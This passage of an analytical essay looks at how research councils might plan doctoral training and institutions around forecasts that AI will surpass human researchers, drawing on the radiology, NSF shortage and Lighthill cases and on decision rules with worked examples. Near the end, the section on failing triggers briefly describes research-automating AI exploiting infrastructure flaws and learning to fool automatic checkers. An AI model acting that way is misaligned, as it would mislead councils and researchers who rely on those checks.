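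AI's full effect on jobs may take longer to arrive than its abilities did. Etingof and Gerovitch expect changes in mathematics to lag behind AI, partly because AI is expensive and institutions are slow. Universities still need people to teach, and donors have endowed some posts, which universities can't easily put to other uses. This slowness makes it hard for universities to prepare, but it may also give mathematicians some protection.

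That protection works only if mathematicians stay. A student can leave in a week, while a department may need a year to agree on new hiring criteria. If many of the 56 per cent who were undecided leave, mathematics could lose a large part of a generation even if universities cut no posts. Departments therefore have good reason to decide soon how they will judge young researchers, including those who have spent years trying to be first to prove something. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann points out that being first was central to hiring and promotion until the end of August 2026.

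### Is mathematics a guide to other fields?

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. He may be right, but AI had advantages in mathematics that it won't have everywhere. According to the Leiden Declaration, companies can generate huge numbers of mathematical problems and train their models on computer-checked proofs. Companies also had a commercial reason to start with mathematics. Howlett reports that the AI industry hopes success there will convince investors that it is on the way to superintelligence.

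Theoretical computer science and some software research share these advantages, so departments in those fields shouldn't expect much more warning than mathematicians had. Biologists will probably have more, because their experiments are slow. But they also need laboratories, which take longer to build than a mathematics seminar takes to organise, so even with twice as much warning as mathematicians had, they could be less able to wait.

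Biologists may also take longer to recognise the warning. Mathematicians had checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning, so nobody could argue for long about whether the AI's result was real. If an AI system proposed a new cause of a disease, other laboratories might need years to confirm it. Until then, universities could have good reasons to dismiss the result, and funders to spend too much on it.

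Jobs in other sciences may be less secure than they are in mathematics. Many mathematicians are paid partly to teach, while many postdocs in biology depend on research grants. A funder can move grant money from people to AI much faster than a university can close a mathematics department. AI could therefore put young biologists out of work sooner than young mathematicians, even if it changes biology more slowly.

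Universities can ask biology students what the MIT researchers asked mathematicians without waiting for AI to transform biology. If a council asked a random sample of its doctoral students the same question every year, it could see their confidence falling long before fewer of them finished.

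## What past planning errors cost

Young mathematicians are deciding whether to leave their field because of what AI may soon do, and people have faced similar decisions before. In 2016 a famous computer scientist said medicine should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and in the late 1980s American officials forecast a huge shortage of scientists. Both forecasts were far off about the jobs people would find. British officials made a different mistake in the 1970s, when they lost confidence in AI research because it had achieved so little.

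### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, according to The New Republic. He added that it might take ten, and that there were plenty of radiologists already. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

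Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was much closer to the truth, at least for reading images. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Some draft reports or pick out urgent scans. Others interpret certain images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better.

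American hospitals still can't find enough radiologists. The table uses figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and an official projection from CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

| Measure | United States |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists, 2016 to 2026 | Up about 10 per cent |
| Advertised jobs, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
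| Average salary, 2025 | $571,000, up 9 per cent in a year |
| Caseloads, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25 per cent |
| Projected employment, 2024 to 2034 | Up 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations |

Hospitals evidently kept training radiologists, and the speciality is still one of the hardest for young doctors to enter. Some students may have taken Hinton's advice and chosen another career. Many articles about the end of radiology appeared in the late 2010s, and Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that such claims still discourage medical students. If so, the forecast has made the shortage of radiologists slightly worse, though an ageing population and the rise in scanning could explain much of that shortage.

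The harm would have been much greater if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so the last trainees would have qualified by about 2021. If careers last 35 years, roughly 3 per cent of radiologists retire each year, and the profession would have shrunk by about a seventh between 2021 and 2026. If hospitals resumed training today, they would get no new radiologists until the early 2030s. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reasonably concludes that the consequences for patients could have been severe.

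### Why reading scans well did not remove the job

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. When AI saves them time on one task, they can spend it on the others.

Radiologists also have more scans to read, partly because AI has made scanning cheaper and faster. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist whose company sells AI tools, says the tools save radiologists close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would let a radiologist handle about 11 per cent more work, less than half the growth in caseloads since 2018.

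Another reason is that AI and people make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, imagines an AI system that finds 95 per cent of the nodules in lung scans, while radiologists find 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI would miss 50. If a radiologist found 90 per cent of those, only five would remain. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because some nodules are hard for both to see.

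AI detection tools also raise false alarms, which somebody has to deal with. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and an AI system detects 95 of them but flags 5 per cent of the healthy patients. It would raise 590 alarms, 495 of them wrong. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says detection tools can slow radiologists down for this reason.

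People have to learn how to check AI's work. In one study, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when an AI system gave them wrong answers. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the AI is wrong. So better AI may change what trainees need to learn long before it makes their training unnecessary.

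Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. This rule protects radiologists' jobs however good AI becomes, but the government could change it. Research has no equivalent rule, so anyone can publish a proof or a dataset without a licensed scientist's approval.

Software also can't do all the work in medical imaging. The San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging technologists, the people who operate the scanners, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Their shortage is weak evidence about demand for radiologists, but it shows how physical work can slow a field down even when software improves.

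Radiology is a good warning against cutting doctoral places because AI has become better at one part of research, but it is much weaker evidence against the forecast that AI will surpass human researchers at all of it. The economist Christoph Herpfer draws a reassuring lesson from radiology, but he makes an exception for AI that can do every part of a job. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, a narrower prediction that would not have supported his 2016 advice.

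### The shortage of scientists that never came

In April 1987 NSF sent more than 2,000 people a study of the supply of American scientists and engineers. The study projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010, according to *NSF Review*, the congressional audit office's testimony to Congress (Wells 1992). A later version projected the figure that became famous, 675,000 by 2006.

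Peter House, who ran NSF's policy research division, used a simple method, which Mervis (1991) describes in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*:

1. The number of Americans of college age had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall for most of the 1990s.
2. House assumed that the share who took science and engineering degrees, historically 4 to 5 per cent, would stay the same.
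3. He treated the record number of graduates in 1984–86 as the number the country would need every year.
4. He added up the gaps between that record and the number of graduates he expected.

As a formula, the shortfall was

Σ (*G* − *r* × *Nₜ*)

Here *G* is the record number of graduates, *r* is the share of young people who take these degrees, and *Nₜ* is the number of people who reach graduation age in year *t*.

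Suppose 5 per cent of 4 million young people take science degrees, which gives 200,000 graduates. If the age group shrinks to 3.4 million, the formula gives 170,000 graduates and a shortfall of 30,000. It would give the same answer whether employers wanted 250,000 graduates or 100,000, because it contains no estimate of demand. House compared the future supply of scientists with the past supply, and many people read the difference as a shortage.

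House's method also left out how people respond to a shortage. Employers can raise pay, workers can move from other fields, and scientists can come from abroad. Kirby and Czujko (1993) report in *The Physics Job Market* that the number of new physics doctorates in the United States rose by 45 per cent in a decade, almost entirely because of foreign students. The number that went to US citizens stayed at around 700 a year.

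Demand then fell. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) attributes the fall to a deep recession and defence cuts after the Cold War. Congress also abolished compulsory retirement, so older professors could keep their jobs longer. House could hardly have predicted all of this in 1987, but he could have given a range of estimates and updated it as conditions changed. The Council thinks regular updates would have reduced the errors and given an earlier warning.

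### How a weak number became a law

People inside NSF knew about the main flaw early on. In October 1985 someone commented on an internal draft that a shortage depends on demand as well as supply, as Marr shows in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, a guide to the documents from a later congressional hearing. In 1989 staff from NSF's statistics division criticised another draft. House rejected their criticisms, according to Marr's *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (2010), which lists the contents of the hearing record.

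The number also changed as people repeated it, and by 1990 a calculation about bachelor's degrees had become a forecast of unfilled jobs. One of House's early drafts led a government task force to warn that the country could be short of 560,000 science and engineering professionals by 2010. The Chronicle of Higher Education moved the date to 2000. A coalition of women's colleges then raised the figure to about 750,000, and in 1990 a Maryland newspaper reported it as a "shortage".

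Politicians and scientists used the forecast to argue for more science funding. Congress cited the 675,000 figure in a 1990 law as a key justification for spending more on science education. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, Richard Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, used NSF's projections to call for 3,000 new doctoral fellowships. House and a colleague wrote that the predicted shortfall had helped justify President Reagan's plan to double NSF's budget.

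NSF's chief lobbyist denied the agency had tied the forecast to specific funding requests, but he admitted it had probably been useful. Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, doubted the size of the shortage but agreed that the forecast had helped NSF win support for a larger budget. He worried that students would crowd into fields with predicted shortages and cause surpluses there.

On 8 April 1992 Howard Wolpe, a Democratic congressman, held a hearing on the forecast. Congress's auditors had contacted nine people whom NSF listed as reviewers of the 1987 study. Eight said they had given NSF no formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember. NSF officials said they had used "review" to mean "professional interaction", including general discussion of related topics. According to *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994), outside experts called the study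 "seriously flawed" and said that many fields had too many trained workers.

### The jobs that graduates found

Kirby and Czujko estimate that universities, national laboratories and companies had about 800 openings for physicists with doctorates in 1992. At least 1,150 new physics PhDs entered the American job market that year, and they had to compete with experienced physicists and people from abroad. One applicant, John Sahr, beat 480 others for a post in electrical engineering, according to Physics Today's *Young Scientists' Network Provides Forum for Electronic Activism* (1993).

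Only 1.6 per cent of physicists with doctorates were unemployed in 1992, but many had temporary jobs, low pay or work unrelated to their training. About two-thirds of new physicists seeking work in America took postdoctoral posts, up from 40 per cent in the early 1980s. Among those who found permanent jobs, the share who took more than six months to do so rose from 7 per cent for the class of 1980 to 22 per cent for the class of 1991.

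These figures describe the job market that NSF failed to predict, but they don't show how much of the damage its forecast caused. A physics doctorate usually took at least five years, so most people who finished in 1992 had started before NSF published its study. Those who started because of the forecast would have finished later, when there was already a backlog of postdocs. The National Research Council says many people who entered graduate school in the late 1980s expecting plenty of jobs were "sorely disappointed", but it doesn't estimate how many had relied on NSF's number.

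Some of the people harmed had noticed the problem early. Kevin Aylesworth, a physics postdoc, saw in 1990 that his friends couldn't find the jobs that officials were promising. He founded a network for young scientists, which grew to more than 2,000 subscribers, and testified at Wolpe's hearing. By then he had left physics research, and he went to work for a lawyer.

### Britain loses confidence in AI

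In the early 1970s Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid flow, for an independent report to help decide which AI projects to fund. This account comes from *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a critical response to the report by McCarthy, one of AI's founders.

Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, promised only a lay person's view of the field, formed over two months of reading and talking to researchers. He hoped it would help council members prepare to study specialist reports. His view was a sensible start to a review, but a poor basis for a decision that would affect the field for years.

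In his 1973 report, James Lighthill supported work on automation and on computer simulations of the brain and mind, but strongly criticised basic research in areas such as robotics and language. British academics and the research council then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an introduction to the report.

People sometimes exaggerate the decline that followed. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, describes the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but it also says that work continued at Essex and Sussex, and at Edinburgh in Scotland. Lighthill may not have caused the whole decline. America's military research agency also cut its spending on AI in the early 1970s. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so some officials may have had doubts before he wrote his report.

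AI research returned to favour in the 1980s. Participants at a meeting in September 1982 proposed a national effort on systems that reason with expert knowledge. This became part of the Alvey programme, the government's £350 million response to an ambitious Japanese computing project. Alvey began to fund AI in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, but this attempt to rebuild was short-lived because the programme didn't secure money for a second phase.

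### Was Lighthill right for his time?

Lighthill had a good technical argument. Many AI programs of the time searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the problem. If a robot has ten options at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about three million years to check them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more steps in the same time.

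John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning. That was true, but they hadn't solved it well enough for robots to work outside very simple settings. AI's founders had also made promises they were failing to keep, including Simon and Newell's forecasts about chess and mathematics. A council that wanted useful robots by 1983 had good reason to spend its money on something else.

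Lighthill's broader judgement was more questionable. Agar traces it to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. A funder who applies this rule to a young field will tend to reject basic research, because practical results may take decades. Today's AI systems can do much of what Lighthill doubted, but they rely on amounts of data and computing power that nobody had in 1973.

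The brain simulations that Lighthill supported may have been more promising than the research he criticised. Neural networks started as simplified models of nerve cells, so they have more in common with those simulations than with the robotics of 1973. He therefore didn't oppose everything that later worked. His report did most harm by reducing confidence in the field as a whole.

It is hard to calculate what Britain lost by cutting AI funding. Continued funding wouldn't have produced modern AI in 1980, and some of the projects that ended might have failed anyway. But Britain might have kept more people who could recognise when the field was improving, train others and take advantage of better computers. The main risk for a council that plans only around existing AI is that it could judge today's systems correctly and still lose the expertise it would need to respond to the next ones.

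### Who paid, and what people could undo

The three cases had very different costs, partly because nobody in charge of medical training followed Hinton's advice.

| | Radiology | Forecast scientist shortage | Lighthill report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people got wrong | Treated one task as the whole job | Treated past supply as future demand | Treated early results as a guide to the field's future |
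| Who lost, or would have lost | Patients, if hospitals had stopped training | Graduates who couldn't find the work they had trained for | AI researchers and students |
| How hard it was to reverse | At least five years to train replacements | Officials could withdraw the forecast, but graduates couldn't recover the years | About ten years before large-scale funding returned |
| A smaller or later commitment | Keep training, and teach trainees to use and check AI | Publish a range, update it and tell students how recent graduates had fared | Commission specialist reports and keep funding several groups |

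A cautious option was available each time, though it might still have done some harm. If AI had replaced radiologists in 2021 and hospitals had kept training them, some young doctors would have wasted years. But hospitals could have first reduced their intake, then watched vacancies and pay before deciding whether to stop training, which would have put fewer patients and trainees at risk.

These errors mostly hurt people other than the forecasters. NSF gained support for a larger budget while graduates struggled to find jobs. Hinton wouldn't have had to run a hospital without enough radiologists. *Testimony of Michael S. Teitelbaum* (2007) argues that universities, employers and funding agencies can all benefit from claims of a scientist shortage, while future students have almost nobody to lobby for them. It doesn't accuse these groups of bad intentions.

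An agency can distort even a careful calculation by leaving out harm that falls on others. Suppose that training too many scientists would do 6 units of harm, 4 of them to the graduates, and that training too few would do 4 units. Using the earlier formula, the agency should expand training only if the chance of a shortage is above 60 per cent. If it ignores the harm to graduates, it will expand whenever the chance is above 33 per cent. A council that cut doctoral places could make the same mistake by ignoring the harm to people who could no longer enter a field.

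Better information would reduce some of this harm. Teitelbaum pointed out that law and business schools told applicants much more about their graduates' careers than science departments on the same campuses did. A council that changes its plans because of AI could require departments to publish what happened to their recent graduates, so applicants wouldn't have to rely on the council's forecast alone.

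### How far three cases can go

Training more scientists without creating lasting jobs for them is the planning error with the strongest evidence of harm, because it has happened several times. American universities doubled their yearly output of physics doctorates during the 1960s. Research money then ran short, many graduates struggled to find work, and the number of doctorates awarded each year fell from 1,600 in 1971 to around 900 in 1980.

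Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the National Institutes of Health's budget for medical research from $13.6 billion to $27.3 billion, partly to help young scientists win grants. But laboratories used much of the money to take on doctoral students and postdocs, who later applied for grants themselves. Teitelbaum argues that increased funding in this system creates demand for still more funding. When the budget stopped growing, applicants were less likely to win grants than before the increase.

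The other lessons are less certain. The radiology case covers one profession in one country, with unusual payment rules and rising demand. Lighthill's report is a single judgement about a field whose most important successes came decades later. People remember both cases, as they do the famous AI forecasts, because the judgements now look so wrong.

Three chosen cases can show that neither acting early nor waiting for results is always safer, but they can't show how often a forecast of AI surpassing human researchers would mislead a research council. To estimate that, a council would need a fuller list of past forecasts, including those it ignored and those that came true. Many councils could start with the decades of old plans in their own archives.

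## When to act, when to wait and how to do some of each

A council might learn from its archives how often forecasts had misled it, but it would still have to decide what to do about this one. Suppose it expects 40 units of harm from reorganising for an AI that never arrives, 100 from being unprepared for one that does, and none from choosing correctly. By the earlier formula, it should reorganise if the probability that AI will surpass human researchers is above 40/140, or about 29 per cent.

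With these illustrative numbers, a council member who put the probability at 25 per cent would want to wait, and one who put it at 35 per cent would want to rebuild. The decision is hard because no evidence available in 2026 could show which of them was right.

Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for decisions like this. People who want to reorganise science now appeal to precaution, those who would plan around existing AI rely on the value of waiting, and those who want reforms that are sound either way look for robust plans.

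### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Governments had often ignored early warnings, such as those about asbestos, because nobody had yet proved the harm. Under the fairly weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

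In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism. Under that version, doubts about AI forecasts aren't enough reason for a research council to refuse cheap preparations, such as finding out how researchers spend their time. The weak version doesn't justify halving doctoral places, which would be far more disruptive and isn't clearly effective.

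Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm couldn't approve a new drug, because it might have side effects, or ban it, because patients might die without it. A research council would be stuck in the same way, since science might be unprepared if it keeps its institutions as they are, and a field might lose its teachers if it rebuilds them. Shifting the burden of proof wouldn't help, because each side could say that the other was proposing the dangerous experiment.

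Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply is good for asbestos but weaker here, because either mistake could do severe damage and people disagree about which would be worse.

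Sunstein also explains why the principle can seem to give clear advice when it doesn't. People mind losing what they have more than missing out on an equal gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A university might therefore fear closing a good department more than delaying a cure nobody has heard of yet.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, tries to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. His version uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, a council that followed maximin would rebuild, because it could then lose at most 40 rather than 100. It would do so even if the forecast had only a 1 per cent chance of coming true, so the conditions for using the rule matter a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

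1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. People care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threat is realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change fits the conditions reasonably well. On the estimate he uses, stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production, which is little compared with a catastrophe. The forecast that AI will surpass human researchers also meets some of the conditions. Its probability is very uncertain, and AI's recent results in mathematics make it realistic. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about much else in this debate agree that far-fetched threats don't count.

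But the forecast doesn't clearly meet the other two conditions. A loss of 40 isn't small compared with 100, especially when it includes people's careers. Rebuilding could also have unacceptable results, because a council might rebuild in time but build the wrong institutions. If the losses from both mistakes simply added up, the council would lose 140.

| | AI arrives and the new institutions work | AI arrives but the new institutions are wrong for it | AI doesn't arrive |
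|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 0 | 140 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A council that followed maximin would now wait, because the worst result of waiting is 100 and the worst result of rebuilding is 140. A council that followed minimax regret, another cautious rule, would still rebuild. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have been. The council's regret would be at most 40 if it rebuilt, but could reach 100 if it waited.

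Two people could therefore both want to be cautious and still disagree about what to do. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and this example supports that view. Precaution is a good reason to make cheap preparations, but it can't show that reorganising science is the safe choice.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of this difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

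A journal can easily decide today who should answer for an AI system's mistakes, but it doesn't know what AI systems will be doing in 2032. By then, thousands of researchers may have built their careers under its rules, which would make the rules hard to change. New institutions could become just as hard to change. An institute for AI-run research would soon have staff, suppliers and former students who wanted to keep it open, even if its results were poor.

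Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often quote the dilemma without mentioning Collingridge's remedies. He wanted people to keep several options open and choose ones that were easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. He treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a mistake would be hard to put right.

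By this standard, a council should prefer ten pilot projects at £2 million each to one institute at £20 million, because it could close the failures and keep the rest. But £2 million might not pay for a good robotic laboratory, so the council would lose some of the benefits of size.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations. Consumers then used more electricity because there was plenty of it, which made the forecast seem right. Similarly, if a science funder moves its grants to AI projects, researchers will propose more of them, and the funder might take this as proof that science is becoming automated. The funder should judge the forecast by evidence that its own spending can't produce.

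Collingridge wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say, but Genus and Stirling note that he didn't explain how to identify those people or give them real influence. A research council could at least start with its doctoral students, who have a lot to lose if it acts too early or waits too long.

### What a council gains by waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped establish the idea of option value. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. If it clears the forest, it can't undo that, whereas waiting may let it find out how valuable the forest is.

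OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could preserve for ever, or preserve at first and clear later. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, preserving it is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, preserving it is worth only 60, while clearing it later is still worth 140. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest for ever would be worth 190 on average, but a government that waited and then made the better choice would get 230. The extra 40 comes from being able to choose after learning how valuable the forest is.

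Clearing the forest immediately therefore has to be worth more than 230, not just more than 190. Similarly, a university that wants to close a department should compare closure with keeping it open and deciding later, not just with keeping it for ever.

Waiting improves a decision only if people learn something useful in the meantime. A council that postpones a decision for three years without collecting evidence will be no better informed at the end. Even with good evidence, waiting can cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of global warming, which continues while governments study it. In science, a student can't recover six years spent training for work that no longer exists.

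*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. An institution can often undo part of a decision, or wait for some of the effects to fade. For example, a university that closes a department but keeps its library and three of its professors could reopen it sooner than one that keeps nothing.

Option value may also matter less than estimating the basic losses correctly. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the usual problems of valuing a forest mattered considerably more. A council that doesn't know whether the loss from being unprepared would be 50 or 500 should narrow that range before it tries to calculate the exact value of waiting.

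### A staged plan

The council in the invented example could also prepare now and rebuild later if the evidence strengthens. Suppose it loses 8 by preparing. It then watches for a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not AI will surpass human researchers, and rebuilds if the signal appears. Because it rebuilds late, it loses 20 even if the signal is right.

If the probability of the forecast coming true is 30 per cent, the expected losses are:

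- **Rebuild now:** 0.7 × 40 = 28
- **Wait:** 0.3 × 100 = 30
- **Stage:** 8 + (0.3 × 0.8 × 20) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 40) = 24.4

The last sum adds the cost of preparing to the losses after a true signal, a real change that the council misses, and a false alarm. Staging is the best plan here, although it can go wrong in more ways than the others.

That changes if the signal comes too late. Suppose acting on a true signal leaves a loss of 80 instead of 20. Staging then has an expected loss of 38.8, which makes it the worst plan. The council would even do slightly better by ignoring the signal, because rebuilding would reduce the loss so little and the signal might be false.

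So staging works only if the warning time is longer than the lead time. The signal also has to be fairly accurate. At a probability of 30 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, staging beats rebuilding now only if the signal is right more than about 73 per cent of the time.

The table shows how the plans compare if the council is wrong about the probability.

| Expected loss if the probability is | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
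|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild now | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| Wait | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Stage, with an early signal | 18.8 | 24.4 | 30 |
| Stage, with a late signal | 23.6 | 38.8 | 54 |

With an early signal, staging is the best plan only if the probability is between about 22 and 35 per cent. But it is never the worst of the three, and its expected loss in the table never exceeds 30, compared with up to 36 for rebuilding and 50 for waiting. A council that can't tell whether the probability is 10 or 50 per cent therefore has a good reason to choose staging. Someone confident in the forecast should still rebuild now, because at a probability of 90 per cent the expected loss is 4 for rebuilding and about 41 for staging.

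### Testing a plan against many futures

Real plans have more than two possible results, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have developed a way to compare plans without agreeing on a forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will be like. Their method, robust decision-making, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it would fail.

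*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used this method. The agency had written a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan on a computer against 200 possible futures, with different assumptions about rainfall, costs and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate.

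The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. The plan generally failed only when three things happened together:

- Rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10 per cent.
- Less of the water reached underground stores.
- Climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

RAND tested a version of the agency's plan that kept the same early projects but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand. If the gap passed a set threshold, the agency would take further action. This cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage early on, which reduced failures to 25.

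The model behind these results assumes that the agency always acts when the gap passes the threshold. Failing in 30 of the 200 futures doesn't mean a 15 per cent chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is. But the example shows that regular checks can provide much of the benefit of a better forecast.

A research council could test its doctoral programme in the same way. It might find that keeping the number of mathematics places constant does serious harm only if AI surpasses human mathematicians by 2032, universities cut teaching posts, and graduates can't move to other fields. The council can't do much about AI's progress, but it can make it easier for graduates to move, so this finding would be more useful than another estimate of when AI will surpass mathematicians.

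Heidari and Mohseni use a simpler version of this test when they assume that AI is already better at research. But a reform that works in that extreme future might be wasteful in others, so a council needs to test it against several. *Adapt or Perish* also distinguishes robust plans, which work tolerably in many futures, from adaptive ones, which people can change as conditions change. Exams without AI are a robust plan, while a verification fund that grows with the number of unchecked results is an adaptive one.

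### Which changes to make first

Sunstein suggests that governments match the strength of their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. A council could use a similar scale for forecasts about AI. The forecasts are already good enough to justify studies and small pilots, but not closing departments.

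The table applies this idea to five kinds of change. The thresholds are only illustrations, as are the lead times for verification funds, pilot institutes and closures. Each council would need to set its own.

| Change | Lead time | How hard it is to undo | Trigger for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Up to 1 year | Easy | Revise the rule if random checks find that more than a fifth of authors ignore it |
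| Verification funds | 1 to 2 years | Fairly easy, by making no new awards | Double the fund if more than a tenth of a random sample of results fail a recheck |
| Pilot institutes | 2 to 5 years | Moderate, and harder as they grow | Expand after five years if other laboratories confirm more results per pound than from comparable groups |
| Doctoral places | About 6 years | Slow, because new students need years to train | Reduce a field's intake gradually if AI matches its best teams on whole projects two years running and recent graduates' job prospects worsen |
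| Closing departments | 1 to 2 years | Very slow, often more than a decade | Consider closure only if the conditions for reducing doctoral places have held for five years and students can learn the subject elsewhere |

Disclosure rules and small verification funds can begin without a trigger, because they address problems journals already have. Pilot institutes can begin now too, if their founders set a closing date and decide in advance what would count as success. Otherwise, the people who depend on an institute will probably find a reason to continue it.

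Closing a department is the easiest decision to postpone. The case for reorganising before AI surpasses human researchers is strongest for changes that take a long time to work, and a university can close a department fairly quickly if AI makes it unnecessary. Closing it early would therefore gain little, and if the forecast was wrong, the university would need many years to replace the staff.

Doctoral places are the hardest case because they are slow to change and slow to restore. If UKRI cut its annual intake of 5,115 students by 10 per cent for four years and then reversed the cut, Britain would have about 2,000 fewer researchers. Halving the intake for the same period would mean about 10,000 fewer, and some departments might no longer have enough people to teach the next students. Councils could also award places one or two years at a time instead of five, but universities would then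 find it harder to plan.

A council can also reduce the harm from being wrong. Collingridge recommended choices that were insensitive to error, meaning that a mistake would make little difference. One example might be a mathematics doctorate that also taught students to check AI's work, run projects and explain results to people in other fields. Its graduates would be useful if AI stopped improving, and would have more choices if it kept improving.

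In the earlier example, suppose this broader training reduced the harm of being unprepared from 100 to 60. The probability at which the council should rebuild would then rise from 29 per cent to 40 per cent. The council would still face a difficult decision, but it would have less to lose by waiting for better evidence.

### How triggers can fail

People and AI systems could both game a trigger. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that systems automating research may find it more efficient to exploit flaws in the research infrastructure than to do the work honestly. If a council counted results that passed an automatic check, an AI system might learn to fool the checker. A company could train its models on the council's test, and a university wanting to save money could pick a threshold it knew AI was about to reach.

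The council could make this harder by keeping the test problems secret, changing them each year and asking people with no financial interest in the outcome to judge the results. It should also look at evidence that is harder to influence, such as whether other laboratories can use a discovery. This would make the test slower and more expensive.

Officials might also ignore a trigger. An official who sets one in 2026 may have left by 2031, and their successor may find good reasons to move the threshold. A council could prevent this by making the response automatic unless it publishes its reasons for not acting.

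An automatic response to a signal is sensible for expanding a verification fund but dangerous for closing a department. With the figures used earlier and a probability of 30 per cent, about 37 per cent of the signals would be false alarms. If the council waited for two independent signals, each as accurate as the original, only about 13 per cent of its alarms would be false, but it would miss 36 per cent of real changes instead of 20 per cent. The extra missed changes are worth accepting before a closure, where a false alarm does lasting harm, but not before expanding a fund that the council can easily shrink again.

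AI might also pass a threshold too fast for anyone to respond. The leap in mathematics that the Royal Society fellows described took three months, so a council that checked once a year could have missed it. Checking every three months would be often enough for a disclosure rule, but it wouldn't help much with a doctorate that takes six years.

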